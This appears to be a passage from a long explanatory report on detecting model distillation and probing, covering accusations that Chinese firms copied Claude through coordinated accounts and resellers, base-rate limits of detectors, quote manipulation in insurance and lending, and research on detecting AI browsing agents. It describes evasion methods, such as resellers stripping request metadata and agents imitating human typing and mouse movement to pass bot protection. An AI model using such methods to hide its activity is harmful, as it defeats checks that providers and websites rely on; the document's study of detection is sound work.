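| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, image understanding | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
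| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, less than half the 1,500 queries per window that gave Liu and colleagues their best results. Their detector caught accounts that did nothing but copy even with 100 queries, so the lower volume alone would not hide such an account. It would help an account that mixed copying with other traffic. By the square-root rule, copying would have to make up about 7.5% of 670 queries to be as noticeable as 5% of 1,500.

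The average also hides large differences between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and if those sent all of its 3.4 million exchanges, they averaged at least 3,400 each. The remaining accounts would have averaged fewer than 600.

Some of the evidence is behavioural, such as synchronised timing and repeated prompt structure. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Another behavioural sign was that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

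Behaviour can show that accounts are acting together, but it rarely identifies their operator. To decide which company was behind each campaign, Anthropic relied on non-behavioural evidence such as payment methods, network addresses and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies each query), and in some cases on reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic does not say which evidence first raised suspicion, or how many honest accounts shared the same patterns.

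The relay that Khilar discusses is the subject of a newer accusation and used each account much less. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and trained Kimi on the answers. The accounts, most of them linked to Singapore and Japan, averaged 56 requests each.

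### The advisory of September 2026

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named the same companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

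The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, software sends the requests through another. Some intermediaries remove identifying information from the requests, which weakens the kind of evidence Anthropic used to identify the companies.

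Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies tell providers to look for:

- continuous use, day and night, without the idle periods of a human user
- an unusual ratio between use through subscriptions and use through the paid programming interface
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once
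- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts
- sudden changes in identifying metadata

Most of these signs concern heavy use of individual accounts. They fit bulk-bought subscriptions, which have a fixed price and save the buyer money only if used heavily. They would not fit the relay, whose accounts sent about six requests a day. Only coordination across the pool, or changes in metadata, might reveal such accounts. The agencies give no detection or false-positive rates for their list.

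### How far to trust these accounts

Anthropic sells the service that it says others copied, competes with the companies it accuses, and used its announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The agencies published their advisory during a trade dispute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar warning by the White House in April and noted that OpenAI had accused Chinese firms too. The Hacker News reported that Google said it had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models. The accusations are more credible because several companies describe the same activity, but each company has a commercial interest in making them.

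The advisory's dates also don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but not in the stated period.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer, without presenting direct evidence, that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns. In July, before the advisory, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot copied American models, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead.

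The published replies come from the Chinese government. In CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a spokesperson for the embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations". CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but quoted no answer from either. The Insider reported that China's commerce ministry said the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis.

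### Honest customers in the same cluster

A company might buy accounts for 300 employees and give them all the same prompt template. Their requests would arrive during the same office hours from one network address, and all the accounts would be paid for with one card. This honest customer would show the same identical patterns, shared payment and coordinated timing that Anthropic observed in DeepSeek's accounts. SecureWorld warns that behavioural rules can easily flag a large business customer, or someone comparing models, as someone trying to copy a model.

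Shared addresses cause the same problem on a larger scale. Cao and colleagues found that most of the addresses from which Facebook users logged in were each used by fewer than 100 people, but a few served more than 100,000 people a day. SynchroTrap therefore requires matching times as well as a matching address. Its clusters can still grow by accident, because an account that resembles members of two groups merges them, even if no account in one group resembles any in the other. To limit the harm, Facebook cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

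Resellers are harder to deal with because honest and dishonest requests can come from the same account. Blocking the account also cuts off the reseller's honest customers, some of whom may not know whose model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot did not tell Kimi's users where their questions went.

### Detection across companies

A copier who spreads probing queries over several AI companies leaves each with less evidence. Suppose the copier hides the queries in ordinary traffic and divides them equally among four equally busy services. Because the evidence grows with the square of the number of probing queries, each company has a sixteenth of the evidence that one company would have if it received them all. If the four companies add up their evidence, they have a quarter of what that one company would have. Each could calculate its own figure and share only the result, without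 showing the others any prompts.

But that total would show only that someone was probing. To find the accounts, the companies have to exchange information that identifies customers. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers' platforms share network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

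This kind of sharing creates risks for honest customers. Network addresses and times of use can reveal a person's habits, and a company that receives an address used by 100,000 people may treat all of them as suspects. A mistake by one provider could also lock a customer out of the others. The companies would also be telling their rivals how much particular customers use their services, which competition authorities may regard as collusion. SecureWorld notes that AI companies have no established mechanism for such exchanges, and that the agencies don't say who should organise them or what legal protection participants would need.

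Payment networks such as Visa avoid part of this difficulty because they already handle payments for many competing banks and merchants. Lenders in many countries have a partial equivalent in credit bureaus, which record a person's applications to different lenders. A bureau can notice when someone applies to nine lenders under one name, but if each application used a different name, the applications would seem to come from nine borrowers unless the lenders also shared details such as the device or the answers on the form.

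## How often do ordinary customers look like probers?

A bureau or network that pools records from many companies also watches many more honest customers. Suppose a shared detector covers a million accounts, 100 of which are probing. It catches 99% of probers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts, which is better than almost anything measured on realistic queries so far. It would then catch 99 probers and flag about 1,000 honest customers, so only 9% of its alarms would be right.

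Catching all 100 probers instead of 99 would raise the share of flagged accounts that are probing only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. The reason is easier to see in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an account is probing are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.99/0.001 = 990, so the odds after an alarm are still only about 1 to 10.

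In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how many alarms would be right on an imaginary small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who also had other duties. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per event, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most 2% of alarms would be right. For two thirds to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one event in 100,000, even with perfect detection. At that rate, lowering detection to 70% would matter much less, because 58% of alarms would still be right. From research on people who run power stations and paper mills, Axelsson concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a device whose alarms were wrong half the time.

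The base rate is sometimes higher. During a card-testing attack on a small charity, most of the payments may be tests. On an ordinary day, the base rate at a lender or an insurer is much closer to the one in Axelsson's network.

An operator could run a second check on every flagged account. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 98 of the 99 probers and clear all but one of the 1,000 honest customers. But if those customers really had sent a series of slightly different requests, the mistakes would not be independent, because a second check of the same requests would flag them again. So the operator needs to know how many honest people do that, and why.

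### Drivers who change their answers

Some of the best figures come from British car insurance, where people can fill in a price-comparison form as often as they like and get quotes from many insurers each time. According to Insurance Post's *Millions are multiple manipulators when seeking car insurance*, data from the firm Percayso Inform showed that only 28.7% of people gave entirely consistent information over the past year, and more than a third altered five or more answers. A detector that flagged everyone who altered five or more answers would flag over 333,000 of the million accounts and catch at most 100 probers, so at most about one alarm in 3,300 would be correct.

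Percayso sells data to insurers, so it has an interest in a high figure. Some of the changes must also be innocent, because over a year people move house, change jobs and have birthdays, and they guess their annual mileage each time. Insurers call the rest quote manipulation, which means giving false answers to get a lower price. It seems to be growing. Insurance Post's *Scale of motor insurance quote manipulation laid bare* reports that another Percayso analysis, of 360 million quotes from 2022 and 2023, found a rise of at least 20%.

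Surveys consistently find that ordinary customers often look like probers, but estimates of how often vary. In LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Insurance Quote Manipulation Flagged* (2022), 48% of about 1,500 people who had bought car insurance online thought it at least somewhat acceptable to misstate information for a cheaper quote. That release puts the figure at two in five in the company's early 2018 survey of 1,500 motorists, but a company blog post, *Quote Manipulation is an Indicator of Higher Claims Risk*, puts it at seven in ten, apparently for the same survey. The rates are lower when surveys ask what people have done rather than what they find acceptable. In Go.Compare's *Fraudulent Britain*, 24% of 2,001 British adults surveyed in November 2025 admitted to having lied when applying for a financial product, and 21% of those, or about 5% of all respondents, had lied about their income.

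However, someone who overstates their income once and sticks to it leaves no sequence of changed answers for a detector to examine, while a truthful person who corrects a mistake does. A small laboratory study tested the link between lying and varying answers. Forty people entered their details on a simulated comparison site, and those who requested more quotes and took longer over them also misstated more for financial gain. In a second experiment with 120 people, a false notice that software was monitoring the answers made people finish sooner and misstate less. An insurer therefore has some reason to be wary of a customer who asks for many quotes, but the experiment connects the quotes with wanting a cheaper policy, and none of the participants was trying to learn how the insurer sets its prices.

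Some customers give false answers for reasons unrelated to price. The Comet's *Fake phone numbers increase car insurance quotes* cites another research firm, Consumer Intelligence, which found that 31% of people enter fake details on comparison sites to avoid sales calls. When the details didn't match the insurers' records, the average price rose by about £126. To a detector that links accounts, a customer who gets quotes for one car under three names from one device looks much like a prober with three identities.

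LexisNexis sells insurers a stateful detector with a very long memory, which compares quotes from across the market and looks for changes in answers such as occupation, years of holding a licence, or where the car is parked overnight. The company's announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Because the product looks for customers who are likely to be misstating their risk, it would flag far more ordinary bargain hunters than probers. It would also flag young people more often, since LexisNexis found people aged 17 to 20 nearly twice as likely as any other age group to alter their details.

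### Loan officers who kept trying

Lenders have published much less about repeated applications. One useful exception is *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), in which the bank's own staff varied the inputs. The study covers 242,011 consumer loan applications that a large European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers typed in each customer's details, and a program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The program automatically refused any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating, which the study calls a scoring trial. They earned a bonus for the volume of loans they made and lost nothing if a loan later went bad.

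The bank's official records included only the last trial of each application. A little-used risk-management system stored every trial, which most officers didn't know. It held 442,255 trials, with an average of 1.83 and a maximum of 69 per application. Here is the log for one customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 in May 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Trial | Time | Monthly income entered | Liabilities entered | Rating | Result |
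|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | refused automatically |
| 2 | 16:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | refused automatically |
| 3 | 16:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4 | 16:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | refused automatically |
| 5 | 16:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | accepted |

Apart from the eleven-minute pause, this could be the log of the lender's prober. The officer changed one figure at a time, about half a minute apart, got three changes of decision in five queries, and went back to a worse answer after one that had passed. By the end, a reader of the log could tell that the cut-off for this customer lay between liabilities of €10,000 and €19,000. But the officer wanted a decision, and anything they learned about the cut-off was incidental.

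The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009, which let Berg and colleagues show that much of this was deliberate. Applications that first scored 12 were acceptable before that date but not afterwards, and the average number of trials officers ran on them rose from 1.93 to 2.76. The average hardly changed for applications that first scored between 1 and 10. Overall, about 16% of the applications that failed their first trial had passed by the last.

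Repeated trials could also have been honest corrections, and a single log isn't enough to tell which they were. The study separates the two explanations by comparing default rates. Among loans that ended exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, against 7.8% of those with one or two. Before the change, the figures at the old cut-off were 12.2% and 7.1%. Away from the cut-off, the number of trials made no significant difference. Defaults were also higher when the trials followed each other quickly and when the officer had reduced the customer's costs or liabilities, which is easier than inventing income, which must be documented. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

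This evidence is good across thousands of loans but poor for judging any single one. About nine in ten of the much-retried loans at the cut-off did not default within the year, and the bank had to wait the full year to learn this.

The same data show how often queries are repeated when there is no reason to cheat. A customer rated 1 cannot get a better rating, yet officers ran an average of 1.45 trials on such customers, perhaps because they had mistyped something or the customer asked about a different amount. So about 31% of the submissions for the bank's safest customers were repeats. The worked example of Wald's test assumed that near-repeats made up 5% of honest queries and 30% of a prober's. If the honest rate were 31%, a near-repeat would provide practically no evidence of probing, and the test would be practically unable to distinguish probers from honest customers.

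Borrowers filling in an online form would probably resubmit it less often than bank staff, who re-enter forms as part of their job and lose nothing by trying again. But the 5% figure was only an assumption, and the one large set of lending records that keeps every attempt gives a figure six times as high.

### Applicants who know why the lender refused them

Refusals also lead to repeat applications, which lenders encourage by giving reasons for the refusal. Nobody seems to have measured how often refused borrowers reapply with changed answers, but their sequences of applications would be easy to predict.

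If the lender tells an applicant that their declared income is too low for a loan of 12,000, the applicant can sensibly add a bonus or second job left off the first form, or ask for less. A dishonest applicant might invent a pay rise. Each response changes only a field that the lender named and leaves the other nine alone, as the prober does. Each also moves the application towards the decision boundary, since the lender's reason is based on what kept the applicant from being approved. Applicants who only just missed approval are also more likely to return, and the decision is likely to flip when they do.

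Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, ten of them from probing accounts. If it refuses 20% of the honest applications and a quarter of those applicants reapply within days, there will be about 500 honest sequences of near-identical applications and ten probing ones. If a detector flagged them all, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

More precise explanations make ordinary customers look more like probers. If a refusal states that an income of 37,300 would have been enough, some people will reapply with exactly 37,300. A few will have raised their income to that level and some will have invented the figure, while a prober might submit it to check that the explanation is accurate. The lender can't treat the number as suspicious without penalising people for taking its advice.

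Sending a worse application after an approval might still distinguish probers from ordinary customers, because a halving search does it constantly, while a borrower who was refused and then approved has no obvious reason to. But the loan officer in the table did it, and so do insurance shoppers when they check whether a higher mileage would really cost more.

### People who probe for good reasons

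Some people systematically vary their queries to learn how a system decides, so they are probers under any definition based on behaviour. They are common in insurance because outsiders have few other ways to find out how insurers set prices.

Two economists at Newcastle University collected 28,327 motor insurance prices from a leading comparison site on four dates, six weeks apart, using 110 profiles of drivers and vehicles each time. They found that 16 firms owned three quarters of the brands (Newcastle University, *Motor insurance comparison websites can reduce, not improve, choice*, 2018). In *Multibrand pricing as a strategy for consumer search obfuscation in online markets* (McDonald and Wren, 2018), they argue that such firms cluster their brands' prices so that rivals drop off a shopper's shortlist. The study took about 440 completed forms, each returning about 64 prices. An insurer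 on the site would have seen batches of up to 110 requests, none of which led to a sale.

Tests for discrimination look even more like attacks, because they work by changing one answer and holding the rest fixed. *Drivers pay a car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* (Lunn, 2024) describes how the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, got insurance quotes for identical drivers at 6,000 English addresses. Quotes were 33% higher on average in the most ethnically diverse areas than in the least. A 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta would have paid an average of £1,975 in one part of Sandwell and £2,796 in another with similar accident and crime scores. The consumer charity Citizens Advice had commissioned a test across postcodes in 2021. Fair-lending testers use the same design with pairs of would-be borrowers who differ only in one trait, such as race.

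Insurers replied that test quotes are unreliable because they can set off anti-fraud checks, which may raise the price. Zafar's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that they mentioned both invented people whose details conflict with outside records and repeated quotes in which only a few conditions change. That may well be true, and it would make such detectors an obstacle to outside scrutiny, but it explains the BBC's result less well. A surcharge for looking suspicious would apply to the same teacher at every address, and a fixed surcharge would make the percentage gap smaller. It could create a gap only if the checks were stricter in some areas, or if the quotes drew more suspicion as the test went on and the more diverse areas happened to come later. Testers can rule out the second by sending their queries in random order.

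The number of forms submitted does not separate these tests from attacks either. The consumer group Which? needed only two forms per insurer to compare drivers who differed in whether they had lived in Britain from birth or since the age of ten. According to Which?'s *Insurers in breach of equality law says Which*, most insurers quoted the same price, but one insurer's quote rose from £766.92 to £994.19. No detector could notice two forms. The BBC's thousands of forms would be easy to notice, but a rival insurer copying a competitor's prices by area would also submit the same driver's details with the same 6,000 addresses.

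A regulator can avoid the problem by asking for the data. *Motor insurance and local area ethnicity*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined the charity's concerns using records of 6 million policies, including insurers' expected and actual claims costs. But official bodies sometimes also test from outside. For the Competition and Markets Authority's *How DCTs treat consumers*, mystery shoppers made 478 assessments of 56 comparison services.

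### A customer accused of distillation

Companies also probe the systems they depend on. A firm that builds its product on a rented language model usually keeps a set of test prompts and reruns them whenever it changes a setting, to check that the answers haven't got worse. Programmers call this regression testing.

*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a post from 24 November 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. An anonymous user wrote that Anthropic had accused a company of distilling its models, meaning that it collected Claude's answers to train the company's own model, and had given the company 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user asked how the company could do so. According to the post, the company trained no models, and the user suspected that its automated regression tests had triggered the accusation.

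Nobody has confirmed any of this. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to anyone in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. Cornelißen finds the explanation plausible because regression tests automatically send many similar requests and systematically store the answers. Several commenters suggested instead that someone had stolen the company's access key. Anthropic has described a market in stolen keys, which mostly come from customers who accidentally left them in public code or apps, and has noted that the provider then attributes the thief's activity to the key's owner. In that case, the detector would have correctly flagged the queries, but the customer would not have sent them.

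The account is at least consistent with Khilar's finding that honest groups who ran a published test set through a model usually set off the alarm. It is also consistent with Anthropic's claim of a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per account, a service with a million accounts could wrongly flag nearly 1,000 of them and still meet it.

Regression tests and copying should look different over a longer period. Customers running regression tests repeat the same prompts after every change so that they can compare the results, whereas a copier gains much less from repeating a prompt that has already been answered. This difference can't help identify the first run of a new test set.

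### When one sequence fits several intentions

Suppose an insurer receives three quote requests for the same driver within ten minutes, the first without penalty points for speeding, the second with six points and the third without them again. The driver may have points that expire next month and want to know how much waiting would save, or may be working out whether hiding the points is worth the risk. The requests could also come from a journalist measuring the surcharge, a competitor copying it, or software shopping on a customer's behalf, which might make all three in a second.

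If all of these people send the same three requests and don't differ in any other way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an alarm does not change the odds from the base rate. The earlier 20% cap on the lender's detection rate assumed that 0.5% of honest applicants behave exactly like probers. The figures for drivers and loan officers don't measure that share directly, because someone can change five answers in a year without searching for a threshold. But they suggest that 0.5% is optimistic for any system that lets people try again for free.

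In 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, ruled on a dispute between Tesco's insurance arm and a driver called Mr B, who had bought a policy from it. Tesco could show that he, or someone acting for him, had got quotes with and without the penalty points on his licence, and that the application used to buy the policy had left them out. Mr B said he had wanted to see the difference in price and that his girlfriend had filled in the form. Tesco let him cancel the policy but recorded quote manipulation as the reason in a database that other insurers use.

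The ombudsman sided with Tesco, and wrote that there "isn't anything inherently wrong" with a customer getting quotes on different information. It becomes quote manipulation when the customer buys a policy on the false version. The quotes would therefore have been acceptable without the purchase. A prober who wants only the prices never buys, so the insurer has the same record as it would for a shopper who found a better deal elsewhere.

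## Does it help to tell software from people?

An insurer that can't tell why someone asked for a series of quotes can still try to find out whether a person or a program filled in the forms. The lender's prober applied nine times at intervals of exactly 20 seconds, which suggests a script. Many defences treat such automation as the warning sign. This works if most probers use software and most honest customers don't, but both are becoming less true.

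### How a website recognises a program

A script in a web page can record the time of every key press, mouse movement, scroll and tap. Security researchers call these measurements behavioural biometrics. Typing rhythm consists of the time each key stays down and the gap before the next one. The site calculates the speed and curvature of mouse movement from a series of recorded positions. The script measures the time spent on each field by noting when the cursor enters and leaves it. The server's log records the order of pages. A borrower normally opens the loan form before submitting it, whereas a crude program may submit the answers without loading the form.

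Other evidence comes from the device. A browser fingerprint combines details that the browser reveals to any page, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Few devices share all the same details, and some combinations are suspicious because the details are inconsistent.

A network fingerprint describes the connection, such as whether the internet address belongs to a home or a data centre. It also includes the list of supported encryption methods that the browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection. The contents and order of this list depend on the software. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found 21 patterns in these lists among the browsers and tools they tested. But people using Chrome produced the same three patterns as Claude for Chrome, a program that runs inside the user's own browser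 and operates it with a language model.

### Experiments with AI browsing agents

AI browsing agents, such as Claude for Chrome, are language models that operate a web browser to carry out tasks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, ran seven such agents on it 1,000 times each, and recorded 56 students doing the same tasks. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded the touches of people and agents in 21 phone apps.

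| Signal | People | AI agents | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Long key presses and gaps, both highly variable | Whole text entered at once, or keystrokes less than 10 milliseconds apart | Wang and colleagues |
| Mouse | A continuous path | A single jump to the place of the click | Wang and colleagues |
| Scrolling | Usually longer and more varied | Sudden jumps | Wang and colleagues |
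| Tap on a phone | 0.05 to 0.10 seconds | Close to zero | Zhu and colleagues |
| Pause between actions on a phone | Mostly very short, occasionally long | 5 to 10 seconds for one agent, 50 to 80 for another | Zhu and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a session came from a person or from one of the seven agents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of cases it found and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.999 using behaviour alone and 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone. Fingerprints worked less well because three of the agents sometimes had identical ones. On the same site, free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a web security company, fully blocked only one agent, probably because that agent identifies itself.

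The high score depended on the task. When the classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. So a lender could not simply buy a behavioural detector trained on a travel site. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence. By then, the prober has sent four applications and narrowed the income cutoff to a range of 2,500.

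The classifier made no mistakes when it used both kinds of evidence, but the test contained only about 110 human sessions. The true false-positive rate could still be almost 3% of sessions, which at the lender would wrongly flag almost 300 honest applicants in 10,000. The students were also a narrow group and may not have included anyone who uses a screen reader or types with one hand.

Detectors built to recognise older bots may miss AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common browser automation tool. They trained four detectors to separate people from simulated bots, then tested them on these sessions. Two neural networks and a random forest classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human, while another tree-based method caught them all. Retraining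 with a separate category for agents removed the errors in all 30 runs.

*Whose Agent Are You? (2026)* reports that key presses and mouse movements were enough to fully identify six agents in controlled tests. It describes one of them, Skyvern, as behaving like a human, although Wang and colleagues easily recognised Skyvern on their own site.

### What happened when agents imitated people

Wang and colleagues tested agents that did not try to hide. Choudhary and colleagues also tested agents that did, including in 524 sessions that reproduced recorded human mouse movements, and their three-category detector caught every session. It relied on traces left by the browser-control tool, such as an unusually low rate of mouse events, rather than on the pauses in which the language model decides what to do next. These traces remained when the path of the mouse looked human. The result holds only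 for agents that use this kind of tool. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, who neither type nor scroll, but removing the typing and scrolling measurements did not affect the detection of agents.

On phones, simple rules became much less accurate when software imitated people, but trained classifiers did not. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where guessing would score 50%. In social-media apps, a rule based on the pauses between actions was 88% accurate for unmodified agents and 60% accurate when an agent disguised its pauses, taps and swipes together. The accuracy of a rule based on the length of taps fell from almost 100% to 62%. Two classifiers that combined 24 measurements still scored over 99%, partly because the disguise added repetitive movements.

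Defences on real websites often catch much less. Fayolle and colleagues protected test sites with nine defences or combinations of defences, and two of the six agents they tried passed all of them. Stealth modes often made agents easier to spot. Combining browser and network evidence still distinguished all six agents from people, but the only people in the comparison were the researchers themselves, visiting from two computers. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable? (2026)* reports that an agent built to look human completed 71 of 80 tasks on sites with commercial bot protection.

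Older bots were already getting past commercial detectors. *FP-Inconsistent (2024)* reports that in late 2023, two of these detectors caught 55% and 47% of 507,080 requests from 20 bot services.

### How much traffic is automated?

Most figures for automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against it. Cloudflare's is the widest public measurement, since about 23% of websites used its services in May 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 to bots. Thales, a French security group, put the share at 53% in its 2026 report but said bots overtook people in 2023, three years before the date Cloudflare gave. Each company sees only part of the web, and they have no common way of counting.

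More independent evidence comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the foundation found that a spike in visits from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots designed to look human. Its revised detection showed that human visits, which had seemed steady, had fallen by about 8%. This doesn't measure bots' share of traffic across the whole web, but it shows that estimates of that share can be too low, because they miss bots that pass for people.

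None of these figures describes loan or insurance forms. Much of the traffic comes from programs that only read pages. HUMAN Security, another vendor, says that traffic from agents that click and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but a growth rate doesn't show how common such agents are.

### When honest customers use software

People increasingly use this software for ordinary tasks. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* describes agents that compare flights, check prices and complete simple tasks for their users. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists an enthusiast whose script buys concert tickets, a visually impaired person with a screen reader, and a company that routes its employees' traffic through a security service. All of them can differ from what a detector treats as a typical human visitor.

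In some systems, automation was never a useful sign of probing. Companies that pay to use a language model through its programming interface send their prompts with software, whether they are copying the model or running a help desk. An insurer that receives quote requests through a comparison site may have no record of typing or mouse movement, because the site passes on only the answers.

Probers don't need software. Anyone can type nine loan applications by hand in a few minutes, and the loan officer in the European bank's records made five trials without a script. Copying the decision tree that Tramèr and colleagues trained on German loan data took 1,150 queries, or about 19 hours of typing at a minute each. Fayolle and colleagues mention that a market for such labour already exists, with poorly paid workers solving CAPTCHAs for bots.

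Suppose that 90% of the lender's probers use software. If only 1% of honest applicants do, signs of automation multiply the odds that an account is probing by 90. If 20% of honest applicants use an agent, the factor falls to 4.5, and if half of them do, it falls to 1.8, even if the detector recognises software equally well in all three cases. Signs of a human hand can also mislead the lender. If 20% of honest applicants use agents, a prober who types the applications, or pays someone to, divides those odds by eight.

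### Agents that prove who sent them

Websites used to recognise well-behaved bots by the name a program gives in its requests and by its internet address. Both can be faked, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses cryptography instead. The company that runs an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

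Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Cloudflare says that both it and Mastercard's Agent Pay are built on Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat explains that shops check signed requests against Visa's registry of approved agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, a request can also state that the agent intends to buy, whether the customer already has an account with the shop and, optionally, how the customer will pay. The signature is valid for a limited time and cannot be reused. The first specifications cover only Visa's network.

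Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature, or how many shops check for one. Wang and colleagues name four of their seven agents as examples of products that do not take part in Web Bot Auth. The standard is also unfinished. According to *terms.txt (2026)*, the working group adopted its protocol draft in September 2026, but the standard still has no agreed format for showing that a customer has delegated a task to an agent, or for limiting what the agent may do.

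*Identity Management for Agentic AI (2025)* explains that Web Bot Auth authenticates the agent's platform to the website. The lender would learn from the signature which company's agent had applied, but not for which customer. Thousands of honest people could share that identity, so a limit on applications per signature would block honest applicants. Visa's scheme also includes details about the customer. *Proof-of-Agentness (2026)* adds that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too, so the signature doesn't show that a language model is involved.

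A signature also doesn't show what the customer wants. Someone could ask an approved agent to apply for the same loan with nine different incomes, and all nine requests would be properly signed. An agent's statement that it intends to buy is more useful over a sequence of requests than in a single one, because the lender can record how often the same customer's agent says this and then buys nothing. But an agent that compares prices for an honest customer will also leave most offers unused.

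Signatures could still make unsigned automation stronger evidence of probing. If 20% of honest applicants used agents and nine in ten of those agents signed their requests, only 2% of honest applicants would use unsigned software. If probers kept using unsigned software as before, the factor would rise from 4.5 to 45. The gain would last only until probers switched to signed agents or typed by hand.

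### Automation as one input to a sequence detector

The lender can include automation in Wald's test by multiplying the likelihood ratio by the appropriate factor. It should do so only once per account, because a customer who uses an agent for one application will probably use it for the next. If it multiplied by 4.5 for every query, an agent that sent five honest requests would push the ratio to about 1,845, above the alarm threshold of 990, with no other evidence.

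Without this input, the alarm on the prober's log came at the fifth application, after four near-repeats. With a factor of 90, two near-repeats are enough, and the alarm comes at the third application, when the prober knows the cutoff only to within 5,000 instead of 1,250. With a factor of 4.5, three near-repeats bring the ratio to 972, just short of the threshold, so the alarm still comes at the fifth application.

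Knowing that a customer uses an agent also helps a lender choose the right comparison. An agent looking for the best loan might request quotes for five amounts within a minute, which would be strange for a person but may be normal for an agent. The experiment by Choudhary and colleagues suggests that a site can often identify agents as a distinct group, so the lender could keep separate reference traffic for them and compare an agent's near-repeats with those of other agents. If honest agents sent near-repeats as often as probers do, the lender would need other evidence, such as whether the agent returns to worse applications after an approval.

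## What should follow an alarm?

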